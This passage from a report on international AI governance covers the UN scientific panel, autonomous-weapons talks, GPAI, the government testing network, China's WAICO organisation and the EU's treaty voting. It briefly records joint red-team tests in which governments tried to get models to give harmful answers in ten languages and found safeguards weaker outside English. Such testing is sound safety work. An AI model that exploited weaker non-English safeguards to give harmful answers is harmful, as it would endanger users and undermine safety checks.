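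Under the resolution, the secretary-general had to seek outstanding expertise and a balance of regions, sexes and disciplines. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not serve. The Panel has 19 women and 21 men, from all five of the UN's regional groups. The nominees included two each from Germany and the United States and one from Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI*. The nationality limit keeps Americans to at most 5% of the Panel, although the Panel later reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

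Panel members serve in a personal capacity and do not take instructions from a government. They must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality. The UN does not review or approve their findings, according to its *FAQ* on the Panel.

Governments still had some influence on the selection, because the secretary-general had to give "due consideration" to member states' nominees. At the appointment, Ukraine expressed concern about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. Disclosing that an expert works for a state institute does not show how freely that person will disagree with the state.

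At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the Panel's members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get clear evidence too late.

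The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the Panel's evidence. The resolution also requires the reports to be "non-prescriptive".

### The vote on the Panel

The General Assembly often approves such appointments without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

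Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the American mission, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She added that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

Spain, which had helped lead the negotiations on the resolution, replied that AI makes countries depend on each other in ways that no state can govern alone. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, called for frameworks that guarantee those countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, Britain gave more conditional support, saying that the Panel's legitimacy would depend on its independence and scientific rigour.

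The American objection is weak as a description of the Panel, which cannot set rules or prescribe policies. The same American government had also let the resolution creating the Panel pass six months earlier without asking for a vote. The objection makes more sense as a worry about where the process might lead. The Panel's reports go to the Dialogue, where the 2027 co-chairs will seek common understandings. A later General Assembly could build something stronger on them, so a government that wants the UN to stay out of AI governance has reason to object early.

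Under majority voting, the United States could object to the Panel but not block it. The Panel went ahead, and the United States still sent an official to the July Dialogue.

### The Panel and the International AI Safety Report

Governments have a more direct role in the International AI Safety Report because they nominate most of its advisory panel. Pakistan, Senegal and Uganda were not among the 30 nations entitled to nominate someone, but each had a national on the list for the UN Panel.

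The UN Panel's members are responsible for their own report, while the Safety Report's advisory panel advises Bengio on a report that other experts write. A government that wants its views heard during drafting is better off with a nominee on the advisory panel than with a citizen serving independently on the UN Panel.

A government may withhold its support from a report even when it is entitled to a nominee, as the United States did with the second Safety Report.

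The two ways of choosing experts have produced broadly similar findings so far. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the two reports converging on issues such as job disruption and biological risks. Both reports also find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system. This is only weak evidence that neither selection method badly distorts the findings, because Bengio has a leading role in both reports and both draw on the same published research.

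### Autonomous weapons: one party can block a treaty

At the opening of the Geneva Dialogue, Guterres also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The Dialogue could not take this up because its mandate is non-military. The main forum for the issue is the CCW, a treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its parties can add protocols on particular weapons, as they did for blinding lasers.

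The UN supports the CCW's meetings, but a UN member has to join the treaty to become a party. The treaty has 128 parties, including the Holy See, which can block a CCW decision even though it has no vote in the General Assembly.

Observers include the International Committee of the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. The parties control how observers take part. On 16 November 2026, the first day of the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Because decisions require consensus, Russia alone could hold up the conference before it discussed weapons.

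Most of the detailed work takes place in a Group of Governmental Experts, whose members represent their governments, unlike the experts on the UN's AI Panel. The group's task in 2026 was to formulate, by consensus, elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be legally binding, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. Leaving the legal form open allowed governments that disagreed about a treaty to keep working on the same text. The group met for ten days and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

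The review conference was supposed to decide the next step on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. On 21 November the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

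The parties instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide only after that whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 were among the CCW's 128 parties and had voted in favour, they would have exceeded the 86 votes needed for a two-thirds majority. The United States had lost the vote on the AI Panel by 117 to 2 in February, but in November either its objection or Russia's was enough to block agreement under the CCW's rule.

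The voting rule explains only part of the difference. The Panel requires little of governments, whereas a weapons treaty could limit what their armed forces may buy and use. A majority could have started negotiations in November, but the United States and Russia would not have had to join any resulting treaty.

The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate diluted. The group has made progress, as Thöni said, by moving from listing elements to drafting an instrument. But the parties have only postponed the decision on the instrument's legal form, and the United States and Russia can each block a binding protocol again in 2028.

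Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines after the CCW's parties failed to agree on a ban. Most states have since joined the resulting 1997 treaty, but the United States and Russia have not.

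## Organisations that states choose to join: the OECD partnership, the testing network and the Shanghai organisation

Countries have seats at the UN's AI meetings because they belong to the UN, but governments must choose to join three smaller bodies that deal only with AI. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) admits a country if all its existing members agree. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together governments that test AI models. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026, is open to any state.

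GPAI includes most of the world's rich democracies, and nearly all the testing network's members also belong to GPAI. Most of the states that have signed up to WAICO are in Asia and Africa. Only Brazil, Kenya, Senegal and Serbia have joined both WAICO and one of the other two bodies.

### What the OECD merger changed

GPAI began in 2020 with 14 countries and the EU. By 2024 it had grown to 28 countries and the EU, according to the *Community* page of its old website. In July 2024 it merged with the AI work of the OECD, which had adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in 2019. The merged body kept the GPAI name, and by July 2026 its members were 46 countries and the EU.

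| | In GPAI before the merger | New since the merger |
|---|---|---|
| OECD members | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Czechia, Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Poland, Slovenia, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Türkiye, the United Kingdom, the United States | Austria, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia, Switzerland |
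| Other countries | Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia, Singapore | Malta, Saudi Arabia |

The 16 OECD countries in the right-hand column presumably became members through the merger. Malta and Saudi Arabia had belonged to neither organisation, so they must have joined separately.

The OECD says GPAI's member countries now take part "on equal footing". This matters most to the eight members outside the OECD. Senegal, for example, has no vote in the OECD but has the same standing in GPAI as the United States.

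The merger did little to make the partnership more global. Fourteen of the 18 new countries are European, and Senegal is still the only African member. China and Russia were not members before the merger and still are not.

### Applying to GPAI

A country that wants to join has to meet three conditions, and keep meeting them afterwards:

- It must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, the non-binding text that contains the principles.
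- It must show that it actively promotes responsible AI, grounded in human rights, at home and abroad.
- It must be able to nominate experts who know enough about AI to contribute to the work.

It must also pay €20,000 a year. The fee is very unlikely to be keeping governments out, since it would raise only €920,000 a year even if all 46 countries paid it.

A government can apply to join GPAI at any time by emailing the OECD secretariat. If the initial review is favourable, the country may be invited to fill in a form, which the secretariat passes to the members unedited. While they consider it, the applicant may also be invited to GPAI meetings as a guest. If nobody objects, the country joins by exchanging letters with the OECD, with no treaty to ratify.

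The first condition is easy to check, because a country either adheres to the recommendation or does not, but it requires newcomers to accept principles that others wrote. The second leaves much to the members' judgement, and Saudi Arabia's membership suggests that they have not applied a strict human rights test. The third is probably the hardest for a small, poor country to meet, because its few AI specialists may already be overworked.

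Admission is by consensus, so the United States could keep China out for political reasons even if China met all three conditions.

### Who decides in GPAI

Ministers from the member countries meet in the Council, which sets the general direction. It met in February 2026 alongside the New Delhi summit. Senior people from business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community also sit on the Council, as do representatives of GPAI's three expert centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo.

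The Plenary, which meets twice a year, makes more of the decisions. It approves the work programme, endorses policy documents and decides on new members. Observers, who include other international organisations, companies and civil society groups, can speak but have no part in these decisions.

Between these meetings, a Steering Group prepares proposals for the Plenary. It consists of the members that want to take part, together with business, civil society and the expert centres. A company, campaign group or government may have more influence here than in the Plenary, because the members have not yet seen the proposal or defended it at home. A member that stays out of the Steering Group keeps its right to object, but it will mostly be reacting to other people's drafts.

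GPAI also has more than 500 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Their working groups follow the programme that the Plenary approves. GPAI's policy documents are not binding, and for a government with few specialists of its own, access to these experts may be more useful than a share in the decisions.

### The testing network

The network grew out of the cooperation between safety institutes that leaders backed in Seoul. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and took its present name, without the word "safety", in December 2025.

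At that point the network had ten members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. All of them except Kenya had endorsed the leaders' text in Seoul. Germany and Italy had also endorsed it, but only the EU represents them in the network.

The network's founders in effect chose one another. The membership had not changed a year later, so the network had not yet had to work out in practice how to admit new members.

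#### Three joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test in time for the San Francisco meeting. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, so each institute could run its own copy and compare results without asking a company for special access. The testers examined the model's academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent answers that a given text did not support.

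The second test covered ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The testers tried to get two downloadable models to produce harmful answers in each language, and found that the models' safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. This finding is useful to governments whose citizens do not use AI in English, since a model that passes an English safety test may behave worse in their language. The testers also used an AI model to grade the answers and concluded that people still needed to check its grades.

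In 2025 the network moved on to testing AI agents, which use software and websites to carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on cybersecurity. The members concentrated on how to run such tests and did not try to rank the models.

The joint tests have therefore mostly produced better testing methods. They do not certify models as safe, and companies do not have to wait for them before releasing a model. Governments also learn little from them about the models that worry them most, because outsiders can usually test a frontier model before release only if its developer agrees. The British and American institutes have arranged this access directly with developers, and Kenya does not gain it by joining the network.

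#### Technical capacity as an entry condition

To take part in a joint test, a member needs computing power and people who can set up the model, run the same tasks as everyone else and explain why their results differ. A government without these can attend the meetings, but it will have little to offer the others and may not be able to use what it learns.

This works as a practical condition, though the founders did not apply it strictly. Australia announced its own institute only in November 2025, a year after the first meeting. Members can also contribute different things. The second test, for example, required fluent Kiswahili speakers as well as engineers.

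China has leading AI companies and many researchers who could run these tests, but it was not among the testing network's ten members, so capacity alone is not enough to join. Trust also seems to matter, because a good test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack contains information about cyberattacks, and a government will be careful about whom it shares that with.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, defend small groups of this kind. They expect the deepest cooperation among countries that are already economic and security allies, because a wider group has less common ground. They prefer many overlapping networks to one central body because if one network fails, the others can carry on. They think this justifies the duplicated work.

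The argument is convincing for sensitive tests, but a rule based on capacity also favours countries that are already ahead. Kerry and colleagues cite an estimate of total AI investment of $763 billion in the United States, $97 billion in China, and $46 billion in France and Germany together. Most governments will not be able to build a serious testing institute soon, however much their citizens use AI. In the same article, Kerry and colleagues call for poorer countries to have better access to the bodies that write technical standards, partly because the standards would otherwise lack legitimacy. That reasoning seems to apply equally to testing methods, which can easily become standards.

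### WAICO's founders and later signatories

Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025. For a year no country formally announced that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Then 29 states, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

Eight more signed two weeks later, Dominica on 30 July and the other seven on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The regional grouping below follows SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which counts Russia as part of Asia.

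| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
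| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

That brings the total to 37. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry was giving the figure as 38, without naming the additional country, according to the state news agency report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026).

All of these states are signatories that still have to ratify the agreement, although the Chinese government calls them founding members. The later eight signed the same agreement as the first 29 and have the same status, but SESEC describes them as "acceding".

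SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the 37 states have nearly half of the world's land and people. That is high for population, since their combined population is about 3.3 billion, or roughly 40% of the world's. China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of those 3.3 billion.

### WAICO's rules

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI and gives it only two organs, a Secretariat and a Council of the member states that takes the decisions.

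| | GPAI | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| How a country joins | Exchange of letters with the OECD | Signing and ratifying a treaty, or acceding to it |
| Conditions | Adherence to the OECD recommendation, active promotion of responsible AI, experts to nominate | None, beyond being a state |
| Who approves a newcomer | All existing members, by consensus | The Council |
| Annual cost | €20,000 | A contribution on a graded scale |
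| States outside | May attend while they apply | May become observers if the Council agrees |
| Companies | Take part in the Council, Steering Group and Plenary | May give money if the Council agrees |

WAICO membership is open to all states, so a regional organisation such as the African Union apparently cannot be a full member. However, SESEC reports that the Council may admit any intergovernmental organisation as an observer.

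No Council existed when the eight later signatories joined. Until the agreement enters into force, a government that wants to sign has to deal with China. A Chinese assistant foreign minister was present when five of the eight signed.

#### Voting

The Council tries to decide by consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. At least two-thirds of all members must be at the meeting.

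If all 38 signatories became members, a meeting would need 26 of them present. If exactly 26 came and all voted, 18 could pass a decision, less than half of the membership. If all 38 came and voted, a decision would need 26 votes, so 13 members could block it. Magliveras makes the same calculation for the original 29 signatories and gets 13 votes, but the quorum would be 20, and two-thirds of 20 rounds up to 14.

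No one, including China, has a veto under this rule, which makes WAICO quite unlike GPAI in how it treats applicants. If the Council votes on new members as it does on other matters, China could not by itself keep out the United States or Japan, though neither currently shows any sign of applying.

#### Money

Each member will pay an annual contribution. The Council will base the scale on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, and may consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. The postal union has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries, so Lesotho should pay far less than China. GPAI, by contrast, charges every new member the same fee.

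WAICO can also accept money from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and can earn revenue from joint projects. The Council has to approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. This rule is hard to apply. If a Chinese cloud company offered to pay for a training centre that used its own software, for example, the members would have to decide whether the company was being generous or promoting its products, and many of them would badly want the centre.

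A member that dislikes how things are going can leave with a year's notice, but it still owes any contributions it has not paid.

#### Entry into force

The agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization needs only three ratifications, compared with five for the Council of Europe's AI convention. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026. 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) prints the full decision, which is a single sentence with no conditions.

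The foreign ministry already describes China as the first state to have ratified the agreement, although a vote in a legislature does not complete a ratification. If the ministry is correct, the agreement needs two more ratifications. WAICO could then begin work with three members while 35 other signatories were still going through their own procedures.

With three members the quorum is two, and Magliveras worries that one vote in favour could carry a decision. That would happen only if just two states attended, one abstained and the rules did not count an abstention as a vote. If both voted, both would have to agree. Still, he is right that an organisation of three is not the global body its name suggests, and he thinks its future would be in doubt if the number did not rise.

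### The overlap between the lists

Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are members of GPAI and have signed the WAICO agreement. Serbia was due to chair GPAI after India. Kenya, which belongs to the testing network but not to GPAI, has also signed the WAICO agreement.

Neither GPAI nor WAICO requires a state to choose between them. GPAI expects its members to accept the OECD's principles, which are broad enough that joining WAICO does not contradict them. The two memberships could conflict later if WAICO agreed on technical standards that differed from those OECD countries use, but for now a government that joins both gets two sets of contacts with few drawbacks. Georgia has gone further and signed both WAICO's agreement and the Council of Europe's AI convention.

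Magliveras mentions a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS, the group that Brazil, Russia, India and China began and South Africa joined soon afterwards. Seven BRICS members are among the 37, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are not. India is in GPAI and hosted the 2026 summit, so it may see little reason to help build a Chinese alternative. Thailand is not on the list either, although its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the opening of the Shanghai conference the day after the signing. Governments can evidently want good relations with China on AI without joining its organisation.

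### China's case: a place for states left out elsewhere

Chinese officials present WAICO as a remedy for unequal representation. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state-run economic newspaper 经济日报, argues that developing countries are badly under-represented and that AI governance is too slow and fragmented. Zhao's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Zhou Haibing, a senior planning official, contrasted China's approach with "closed and exclusive" development and technological monopolies. According to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese research institute describes the alternative to WAICO as an American approach built on export controls and small, exclusive groups.

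The membership lists support this argument. GPAI has one African member and the testing network has another, while WAICO has 13 African signatories. Of WAICO's 37 named signatories, 33 belong to neither GPAI nor the network.

"Left out" describes some of the 37 signatories better than others. All of them have a seat at the UN. Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa are in the G20, though South Africa signed in Shanghai in the year that the United States was keeping it out of G20 meetings. A country such as Indonesia could also have applied to GPAI, though the expert requirement and the consensus rule would probably discourage many governments from trying.

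WAICO's planned work also suits poorer countries. SESEC lists three priorities: training and research cooperation, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. Testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, the testing network's main work, is not among them. The agreement's purposes do include addressing AI's risks, and the chair's statement from the Shanghai conference called for leading companies to put guardrails on their models.

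BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026) reproduces a speech in which President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. He also promised a Chinese AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, and AI centres with ASEAN, the African Union and four other groups.

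The 5,000 places come to 1,000 a year, or seven or eight a year for each developing country. The early warnings could save lives. But China made these offers, and Xi addressed them to developing countries in general, so they do not show what a state gains by joining WAICO.

### The critics' case: an instrument of Beijing

The United States objected to WAICO before there was an agreement. In a commentary, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) acknowledged that the State Department had warned of "techno-authoritarian governance" spreading through the new body, but dismissed the warning as a reflex. CGTN also promised that companies would have voting rights in WAICO, whereas the agreement leaves decisions to a Council of states.

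The American warning overstates what the agreement does. None of the functions that Magliveras lists would require a member to censor or monitor anyone. Several signatories have authoritarian governments, but that is not a result of WAICO.

One of WAICO's functions is to align its members' technical standards and governance rules. RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists harmonising standards first among WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). SESEC points out that most of the members have limited technology of their own. It compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether members will simply adopt Chinese-led standards.

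This could happen without any pressure. Suppose Zambia needs software to help nurses read X-rays. WAICO's matching platform finds a Chinese supplier, and Zambian engineers train in China to maintain the system. When the Council later discusses a common standard for medical AI, Zambia has good reason to support one that its software already meets. If enough members made similar choices, China would have a large say in the standard, even though it has only one vote.

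Western governments have the same kind of influence. A country that joins GPAI has to adhere to the OECD's principles, and supporters of the G7's code of conduct had to accept it as written. So besides asking whether smaller members of WAICO adopt rules written elsewhere, one would have to ask whether the rules are any good and whether a member that refused them would lose its access to training or technology.

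Magliveras also suggests that China could use WAICO to influence the UN. WAICO could ask to take part in the Global Dialogue as an international organisation, which would give China's views another outlet. He also imagines the UN's Scientific Panel drafting a legal instrument based on WAICO's work. That is much less likely, since the Panel's reports may not prescribe policy. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, notes that Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai, but his presence gave WAICO no role in the UN process.

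China's influence will probably be greatest at the start. The Council still has to elect a chair, settle its procedures, adopt financial regulations and fix each member's contribution. If the agreement enters into force with three members, China and two others could make these decisions before the remaining signatories ratify. A two-thirds majority could change the decisions later, but by then the Secretariat would have been hiring staff in Shanghai and starting projects under the first set of rules.

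## Regional bodies: when the EU, the African Union or ASEAN has its own seat

Apparently, only states can become full members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, but some other forums give regional bodies a seat. The EU sits in the G7, the G20 and the network that tests AI models, and the African Union (AU) has sat in the G20 since 2023. ASEAN, the association of 11 Southeast Asian countries, has no permanent seat in any of these forums.

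A regional body can be a member of a forum or a party to a treaty in its own right, or it can attend as an observer or guest. It can also give its own members a place to agree on a common position or write rules for themselves. The EU does all of these, while ASEAN mostly does the last.

A regional body with its own seat cannot always bind its member countries. The AU and the EU are both full members of the G20, but only the EU can turn a promise it makes there into law across its members.

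### The EU in the G7 and G20

The EU has taken part fully in the G7 since 1981 as a "non-enumerated" member, meaning it isn't counted among the seven, according to the World Economic Forum's *4 things you need to know about this week's G7* (2016). EUbusiness, writing when the group included Russia and was called the G8, described the European Commission as having every privilege and obligation of membership except the right to host and chair a summit. The EU has never held the G20 presidency either, so it has never had the powers that the United States used against South Africa in 2026.

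France, Germany and Italy have their own seats in both groups. Because the groups decide by consensus, the EU's seat gives Europe one more participant that can object, but no extra votes. Smaller countries such as Estonia and Portugal gain the most from the EU's seat, since they have no other regular way to take part.

The EU may have more at stake in an argument about AI than France or Germany alone, because the main AI law in both countries is an EU law. At the G7's Evian summit in June 2026, there was some vague movement towards a framework for AI governance, along with differences between the United States and the EU, according to an analysis from the G7 Research Group.

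### Almost a member at the OECD

The EU's participation in the OECD's work dates back to a protocol signed in December 1960, when the OECD was founded. The protocol, as published by the OECD, provides that the Commission's predecessors "shall take part in the work of that Organisation".

In practice this gives the European Commission "almost the same rights as Member countries", according to the OECD. Its representative can speak at any point, whereas observers often have to wait until the end of a session. The representative can also propose changes without restriction, help write legal texts and serve on the bureau of a subsidiary body. But the Commission has no vote and does not formally take part in adopting the OECD's legal acts.

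The Global Partnership on AI lists the EU as a member, which suggests that the EU can block an applicant under the partnership's consensus rule. But according to a footnote to the OECD's membership list, the EU takes part under the 1960 protocol. If the protocol's limits apply here too, an EU objection may have no formal force. This hardly matters in practice, because any of the 23 EU countries that are members could object instead. The EU's seat is more useful to Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus and Romania, which are not members themselves.

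The EU is also a full member of the testing network. France has its own seat there, but the other 26 EU countries take part only through the EU.

### The most privileged observer at the United Nations

Only states can be members of the UN, so the EU is an observer in the General Assembly. The Assembly's resolution *Participation of the European Union in the work of the United Nations* (2011) gives it special rights. The resolution passed by 180 votes to none, and Syria and Zimbabwe abstained, according to the United Nations.

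In the UN General Assembly, the EU may speak among the representatives of major groups of states, circulate documents under its own name and reply once on each agenda item. It may propose amendments orally, but the Assembly votes on them only if a member state asks. The EU cannot vote, co-sponsor a resolution or put forward candidates, and its representatives sit with the other observers.

Suppose the General Assembly were deciding whether to continue the Global Dialogue on AI Governance after 2027. The EU could speak in favour and suggest an amendment about safety testing. Estonia or another member state would then have to ask for a vote on it, and each EU country would vote separately. If they all agreed, the EU position would have 27 votes behind it, far more than if the EU cast a single vote for all of them. The EU would probably have no position to present if its members disagreed, since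 the resolution only lets it present positions they have agreed on.

The AU and ASEAN are also observers in the General Assembly. Under the 2011 resolution, another regional organisation with observer status can request similar rights if its members have agreed to let its representatives speak for them. That condition would be hard to meet for an organisation whose members often want to speak for themselves.

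### One treaty party for 27 countries

The EU has ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the EU's member states are not supposed to join. This is the reverse of the position at the UN.

*Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the European Union, 2026) explains why the EU joins the convention without its member states. Under the EU's treaties, only the EU can conclude an international agreement that may affect its common rules. The AI Act contains such rules and covers much of the same ground as the convention, so by adopting it the member governments lost the power to join the convention separately. They therefore concluded that "only the Union should become a party".

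Under the EU's plan, the three member-state ratifications that the convention still needs will therefore have to come from outside the EU.

EU governments have kept close control over how the Commission uses the EU's seat in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will oversee the convention. The Commission must involve them in forming any position and will invite each of them to send one person with its delegation. At a first meeting of five parties, the EU's delegation could easily be larger than the other four combined.

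The Commission must also stay out of any discussion of AI activities that protect national security. France and Germany will not be parties, so they will have no seats and cannot discuss these activities either. If Japan or Britain joined and raised the subject, nobody could answer for the EU or its governments.

To limit the precedent, the governments want to decide case by case whether the EU, its members or both should join future AI agreements.

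### How many votes the EU will have

The final convention contains no rule on how to count the EU's votes. The December 2023 draft included one that the secretariat had proposed, in brackets because the negotiators had not agreed on it. On matters within its powers, the EU would have had one vote for each member state that was a party to the convention. The EU and those states could not both have voted on the same matter.

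The second part prevents double counting. If 12 EU countries had joined, for example, either the EU could cast 12 votes or the countries could cast one each, but not both.

The negotiators dropped the whole paragraph. The final text, which the European Commission reproduced for EU governments, leaves the matter to the Conference's rules of procedure. The Conference must adopt those rules by consensus, and the EU will ask for 27 votes in them.

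The EU has good reason not to revive the old formula, which bases its votes on the number of EU countries that are parties. Under the EU's plan, no EU country will be a party, so the EU would have no votes.

The table gives an invented example in which the Conference consists of the EU and nine non-EU states, which have one vote each. In two of the cases, 12 EU countries are also members.

| Rule | Votes on the EU side | Other votes | EU side's share |
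|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for each party, with no EU country a party | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 2023 draft, with no EU country a party | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 2023 draft, with 12 EU countries as parties | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| The same, but without the ban on double voting | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| 27 votes for the EU, with no EU country a party | 27 | 9 | 75% |

The EU's proposal would avoid counting any country twice, because the 27 member governments would have no votes of their own. But at first the EU could win any vote by itself, even one that needed a two-thirds majority. If all 20 of the other current signatories ratified, the EU would have 27 of the 47 votes, still a majority but short of two-thirds.

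The EU argues that 27 votes would reflect its weight in the Council of Europe, where its countries make up 27 of the 46 members. Smaller parties could cite the Council of Europe's explanatory report, which provides for "equal participation of all Parties" in the Conference's decisions. Both arguments are reasonable. It would seem odd for the EU, with 450 million people, to have the same single vote as San Marino, but if one party could always outvote the rest, the others would have little reason to attend.

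Since the rules require consensus, Norway or Japan, if either were a party, could block the EU's request. If one did, the Commission would propose authorising the member states to join alongside the EU, which could give the EU side 27 votes under an ordinary rule of one vote per state. A refusal might only delay the result, though perhaps for years, because each country would have to complete its own procedure. Once they had joined, the Conference would need a rule against double voting after all.

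It would be easier for the parties to agree to take all important decisions by consensus, not just the decision on procedure. One objection would then count for as much as 27 votes, so the other parties would no longer fear the EU's majority.

### Why an EU signature reaches further

Agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states. Once the convention is in force, Hungary will therefore have to respect it under EU law, although its government has not signed it. If a government breaks EU law, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines.

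The EU can also regulate companies directly. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies to companies in every member country without a new national law. Neither the AU nor ASEAN has passed anything comparable on AI.

But ratifying the convention may change very little inside the EU, because the governments decided to carry it out "exclusively" through EU laws, most of which already existed. The main new effect is that repealing the AI Act without replacing it would break a commitment to other countries. The convention is worded loosely enough that the EU could still weaken the Act considerably.

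EU member states will also apply EU rules in their dealings with one another, as the convention allows. If a French hospital buys a diagnostic system from a German company, the AI Act will govern the sale. The Council of Europe says the same can apply to other countries that follow EU rules as participants in the EU's internal market. The convention still applies in full between the EU and an outside country such as Japan.

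An EU endorsement of a summit declaration has no such legal force, but member governments still look at the text beforehand, as they did with the Paris statement. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft of the New Delhi text that officials sent to the governments' working party on telecommunications. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, was to endorse the declaration for the EU, according to the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026).

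### The African Union at the summits

The African Union has 55 member states and became a full member of the G20 in September 2023, when India was host. Before that, it attended as a guest.

Neither the African Union (AU) nor ASEAN was among the seven multilateral organisations on Britain's attendance list for the Bletchley AI summit, and neither endorsed the texts from Bletchley or Seoul. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed them as individual countries. The African Union Commission, the AU's secretariat, endorsed the Paris summit's statement in 2025.

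The Prime Minister of Canada published a list of those that endorsed the Paris statement. It includes the EU and all 27 of its members. It also includes the African Union Commission, but only seven of the AU's 55 members: Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. Four of the ten countries then in ASEAN endorsed the statement, but ASEAN did not.

The endorsement by the Commission, their secretariat, does not make the other 48 African governments endorsing states, though they may have agreed with the whole text.

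It is less clear which regional bodies endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The Indian government counted two international organisations among the endorsers. One was the EU, which the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) lists alongside 89 countries. If India's count was right, at most one of the AU and ASEAN endorsed it.

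### Africa's AI strategy

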